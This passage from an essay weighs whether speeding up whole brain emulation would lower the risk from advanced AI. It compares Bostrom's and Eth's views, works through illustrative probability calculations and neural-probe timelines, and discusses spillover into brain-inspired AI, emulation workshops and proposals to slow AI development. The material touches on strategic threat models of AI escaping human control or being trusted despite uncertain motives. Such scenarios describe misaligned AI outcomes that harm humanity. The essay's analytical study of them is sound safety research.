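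Bostrom also expected a cruder form of emulation to arrive between brain-like AI and a faithful copy. In his 2014 article for The Conversation, he wrote that it would probably produce "a distorted human-ish mind". A push for emulation might therefore produce two worrying kinds of mind, brain-like AI and a distorted emulation, before a trustworthy one.

Even if speeding up brain emulation made it arrive before AI, AI would still come later. People would then have to survive two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to AI, instead of the one they would face if AI came first. Bostrom expected AI to eventually become more powerful than emulations, since its designers aren't limited to the structure of a brain.

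The later transition should at least be easier, for several reasons that Bostrom gave, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the chapter. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would be less of a shock. The minds trying to control it would be closer to it in ability. The leading group might also have the longer lead that Salamon hoped for. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but its effect on total risk was unclear. Eth read him as leaning towards de novo AI first.

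Eth preferred emulation first. He thought its arrival would not be very dangerous, because the world already had seven billion human-level minds and none of them had taken over. He was more concerned with how emulations would handle the arrival of AI. Like Salamon, he hoped for a team of well-chosen, fast-thinking emulations, and he added that they could provide much more of the feedback from which an AI might learn human values. He admitted that the market selection Hanson described might prevent the emulations from being chosen well, and that firms in such a competitive economy might neglect safety.

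He added that if such a team could not make AI safe, ordinary people would be even less likely to. That may be true, but it compares only the final step, making AI safe. Waiting for the team also means surviving the arrival of emulations and any spillover from the research leading to them.

### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 if de novo AI comes first and 0.35 if brain-like AI does. If emulation comes first, suppose its arrival has a 0.8 chance of going well and, if it does, AI then has a 0.7 chance of going well with emulations' help. The chance that both go well is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, so with these numbers emulation first is the best of the three.

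Now suppose that de novo AI is certain to come first unless somebody pays for a large push towards emulation. The push gives emulation a 15 per cent chance of coming first and brain-like AI a 25 per cent chance, leaving 60 per cent for de novo AI. The chance of a good outcome becomes

0.60 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.56 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.47

The push for emulation has reduced the chance of a good outcome below 0.5, even though it made the best order, emulation first, more likely. That chance is 0.06 higher if emulation comes first than if de novo AI does, and 0.15 lower if brain-like AI comes first. For the push to break even, it must make emulation 2.5 times (0.15/0.06) as likely to come first as brain-like AI.

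That ratio changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | De novo AI first | Brain-like AI first | Emulation first, AI later | How many times likelier emulation must be than brain-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 2.5 |
| Emulations make AI much safer | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.7 |
| Emulations help only a little | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | No ratio is enough |
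| AI is very dangerous on every route | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.5 |

Bostrom and Eth disagree mostly about how much emulations would help with the later transition to AI. If the chance of surviving the arrival of emulations is 0.8, emulations have to raise the chance of surviving the transition to AI from 0.5 to at least 0.625 to make up for the extra danger.

The last row is consistent with one of the conditions *Superintelligence 27* gives for promoting emulation, pessimism about people's ability to control AI. Someone who thinks unaided humans will almost certainly fail has little to lose by trying to get emulation first. Another condition is that emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time. This makes sense because speeding up emulation can change which comes first only if the two are close.

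The calculation ignores when the technologies arrive. If a push brings brain-like AI forward by ten years, safety researchers have ten fewer years to work, which may be worse than changing only which technology comes first.

It also leaves out other uses of the money. Suppose a grant could raise emulation's chance of coming first from 1 to 2 per cent with no spillover. On the starting numbers, this would add 0.0006 to the chance of a good outcome. If the same grant went to AI safety research and raised the chance of a good outcome from de novo AI from 0.50 to 0.51, it would add about 0.01, roughly sixteen times as much.

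### Research that favours emulation

Eth hoped to avoid the spillover problem by finding a technology that helps emulation more than it helps brain-like AI. He proposed nanoscale neural probes, a great many of which would work at once inside a living brain to record chemical and electrical signals. Nobody had built such a system.

He argued that much of the brain's processing happens inside neurons and at their synapses, and that existing scanners of living brains are far too coarse to follow it. He doubted that the scans of dead tissue described in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap could supply enough detail, even combined with laboratory experiments, partly because neurons in a dish can behave differently from neurons in a brain. Building a brain-like AI requires much less detail, because if part of the brain remains a mystery, an engineer can invent something else that does the same job.

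Probes would help brain-like AI too, so they might let it overtake de novo AI. Eth thought they could still reduce the chance that brain-like AI comes first, because emulation and brain-like AI depend on similar research and would probably arrive close together. De novo AI is a separate technology and could arrive much earlier or much later than both. Suppose probes bring brain-like AI forward by four years and emulation by eight:

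| Case | De novo AI | Brain-like AI | Emulation | First without probes | First with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De novo AI is slow | 2055 | 2040, moved to 2036 | 2042, moved to 2034 | Brain-like AI | Emulation |
| De novo AI is fast | 2030 | 2045, moved to 2041 | 2047, moved to 2039 | De novo AI | De novo AI |
| De novo and brain-like AI are close | 2040 | 2042, moved to 2038 | 2050, moved to 2042 | De novo AI | Brain-like AI |

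Eth's argument works if de novo AI is slow, but fails if de novo and brain-like AI are close. If de novo AI is fast, probes don't affect which comes first, and late 2026 looks most like this case.

Another difficulty is that the probes would record in detail how living neurons change with experience, which is probably the best evidence anyone could have about how the brain learns. Eth valued probes because emulation needs that evidence. On the net-harm view, the brain's learning rules are among the most dangerous things to discover, and static wiring maps are the part of the research most likely to be safe. A cautious funder would therefore make nearly opposite choices depending on which view they accepted.

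### Whether spillover still matters

Spillover from neuroscience to AI has so far been small. Even the writer who made the net-harm case thinks few ideas have crossed over, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists yet understand. The strongest AI systems of 2026 owe very little to new brain data.

Some investors expect the brain to contribute more. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) relays a report that Flourish, which is developing brain-inspired AI, raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. The company hopes to make models that need much less power than language models. By its figures, a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information. One of its neuroscientists has described wanting to collect brain data at several scales to find the brain's "core algorithm". If emulation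 researchers found cheaper ways to gather such data, Flourish would probably use them.

The net-harm essay argues that emulation research is not excused by the fact that a company, Flourish, is already looking for the brain's algorithms, because a determined emulation project might find things that Flourish would have missed, and Flourish could then use them. The essay makes an exception for the case where another group has already discovered the dangerous algorithms but has not yet turned them into a powerful AI. An emulation project would then have little left to reveal, and racing to finish it might be worth trying.

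If de novo AI is as far ahead as it looks, a push for emulation would do little good or harm. Suppose a push now gave emulation a 1 per cent chance of coming first and brain-like AI a 2 per cent chance. On the starting numbers, the chance of a good outcome would fall from 0.5 to about 0.498. So small a drop is hardly a reason to oppose the research, but it gives no reason to fund it as a safety measure.

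If progress with present methods stalls, emulation might have time to catch up. But AI companies would also be looking hard for new ideas, and a brain's ability to learn from little data on little power might be what they needed. So spillover would be most likely in the same circumstances that would give emulation a real chance. An advocate of emulation can't argue that the success of language models makes spillover unlikely while also counting on language models to fall short.

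### Those who now back the work

Rapid progress in AI has persuaded some people that emulation research is urgent. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a two-day meeting of about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, chaired by Sandberg and Allison Duettmann, who runs the institute. Foresight, a non-profit that supports speculative technologies, argued that human-like software minds might reduce the danger from unaligned AI, provided that human-level AI is not extremely close, that a concerted effort can speed up emulation a great deal, and that the effort does not create other serious risks.

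The participants acknowledged in their report that understanding the core of human cognition "might fast-track AI progress", and that there had never been a consensus on how serious this spillover was. One speaker, Lisa Thiergart, stressed keeping technical findings confidential. Most replies to the worry were about compensating benefits. Emulation research might improve human feedback to AI systems, and better brain-computer links might help people supervise those systems. None of this shows that the benefits would outweigh the acceleration, and the participants described their discussion as exploratory and speculative.

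More than sixty people attended the next meeting, in Berkeley in May 2024. Rao writes that it divided the field into "hi-fi" emulation, which models a brain from detailed biological data, and "lo-fi" emulation, which trains a model on recordings of brain activity and behaviour until it imitates them. The other two approaches were to improve human intelligence and to build features such as empathy into AI.

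Lo-fi emulation looks quicker, and its supporters point out that the result would be easy to modify and would work with the methods AI companies already use, but those are disadvantages for anyone worried about spillover. The approach also relies on machine learning for the parts of the brain that nobody has measured, which removes much of the reason for trusting an emulation. The participants who worked on hi-fi methods considered theirs safer, though they thought a combination might be useful.

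*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) takes a more selective approach. It judges each proposal partly by whether it would improve safety without drastically increasing what AI can do, a test that is needed because of spillover. It proposes imitating particular human features, such as the way our vision copes with misleading images or our ability to cooperate, rather than copying human nature wholesale, since people also fight wars and favour their own groups. It also proposes using neuroscientists' methods to study what happens inside AI systems, which could help safety without brain emulation.

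This is a better answer to the net-harm argument than the value of a finished emulation, because research that improves safety at every stage does some good even if nobody finishes an emulation. The answer works less well for the detailed brain models that Mineault and colleagues also discuss. They think such models are probably many years away. They say plasticity and learning rules are perhaps the most important missing pieces, and recommend investigating them and adding them to the models. A successful model would need these pieces, but an AI builder who wanted to learn from the brain would need them too.

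The supporters are again a small group. Zanichelli attended both workshops, helped write *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, and was a lead author of the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation. The agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they came from independent groups, though the overlap does not make the supporters' judgement wrong.

### How long AI would have to wait

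Instead of speeding up emulation, people could try to slow down AI. How long a delay they would need depends on how long emulation would take, and estimates differ widely. At the 2023 meeting, Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and thought somebody could scan every synapse in one year for less than $100 million. Another group there wanted a model that included the brain's non-neuronal cells, and expected a complete one to take 50 years.

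The 2024 participants produced rough estimates for comparing approaches, without full agreement:

| Approach | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-fi human emulation | $2–4 billion | About 10 years to develop the methods, and about 5 to construct the first emulation |
| Lo-fi human emulation | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
| Lo-fi mouse emulation | $20 million or more | 4 years |

These figures are probably too optimistic. Schons hopes a first human wiring map alone might cost $100 billion, which is 25 to 50 times the hi-fi estimate for mapping, recording and running the model combined. Rao also reports that the working group on lo-fi emulation allowed 20 years for a comprehensive human model, nearly three times the figure in the table. Fifteen years for a hi-fi emulation therefore looks more like an optimistic estimate than a central one.

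Suppose that human-level AI is three years away at its present speed and emulation is fifteen. For emulation to come first, AI would have to progress at less than a fifth of its present speed for all fifteen years. If speeding up emulation cut its time to ten years, AI would still have to progress at less than 30 per cent of its present speed.

In 2017 Eth advised against trying to slow AI. Eth argued that far more people were working on the risky technologies than on safeguards, so one more person could make a larger difference by working on safeguards. Companies with money at stake would resist any slowdown, and the attempt might lead researchers to dismiss every call for safety as alarmism. If only the careful developers slowed down, the careless ones would take the lead.

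The politics have since changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he agreed. Eth had not expected such calls to come from the people with the most money at stake, but his warning about careless developers still applies to any company or country that refuses to take part. Waiting for emulation would also require nearly halting AI development, not just pacing it, for longer than the present AI industry has existed.

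A halt that long would also be fragile. Even with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year, it would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 46 per cent chance of lasting fifteen. It would have to cover brain-like AI as well, because a ban that exempted neuroscience would direct money and talent towards the route Bostrom considered least safe. Regulators would have to decide which brain research counts as AI development, and much of it could be both neuroscience and AI development.

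*Superintelligence 27* points out that people alive today will die within the next century unless advanced technology saves them, so anyone who gives most weight to those people has a reason to want that technology sooner. That reason is weaker if the technology is likely to kill them.

An AI slowdown and an emulation programme could support each other to some extent. Neuroscientists already use AI to trace neurons, and they could keep using such tools while governments restricted only the most powerful systems. Salamon raised a bolder version, in which people use a partly controlled AI to produce emulations, which then help build something better. This would avoid the long wait, but people would have to trust an AI with uncertain motives to handle the details that determine whether the copies are faithful.

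If governments and companies could hold AI back for fifteen years, they could also spend those years making AI itself safe, and they would start to benefit long before the first emulation ran. Emulation would be worth adding if AI safety researchers seemed likely to fail however much time they had. Otherwise, most of the benefit would come from the delay.
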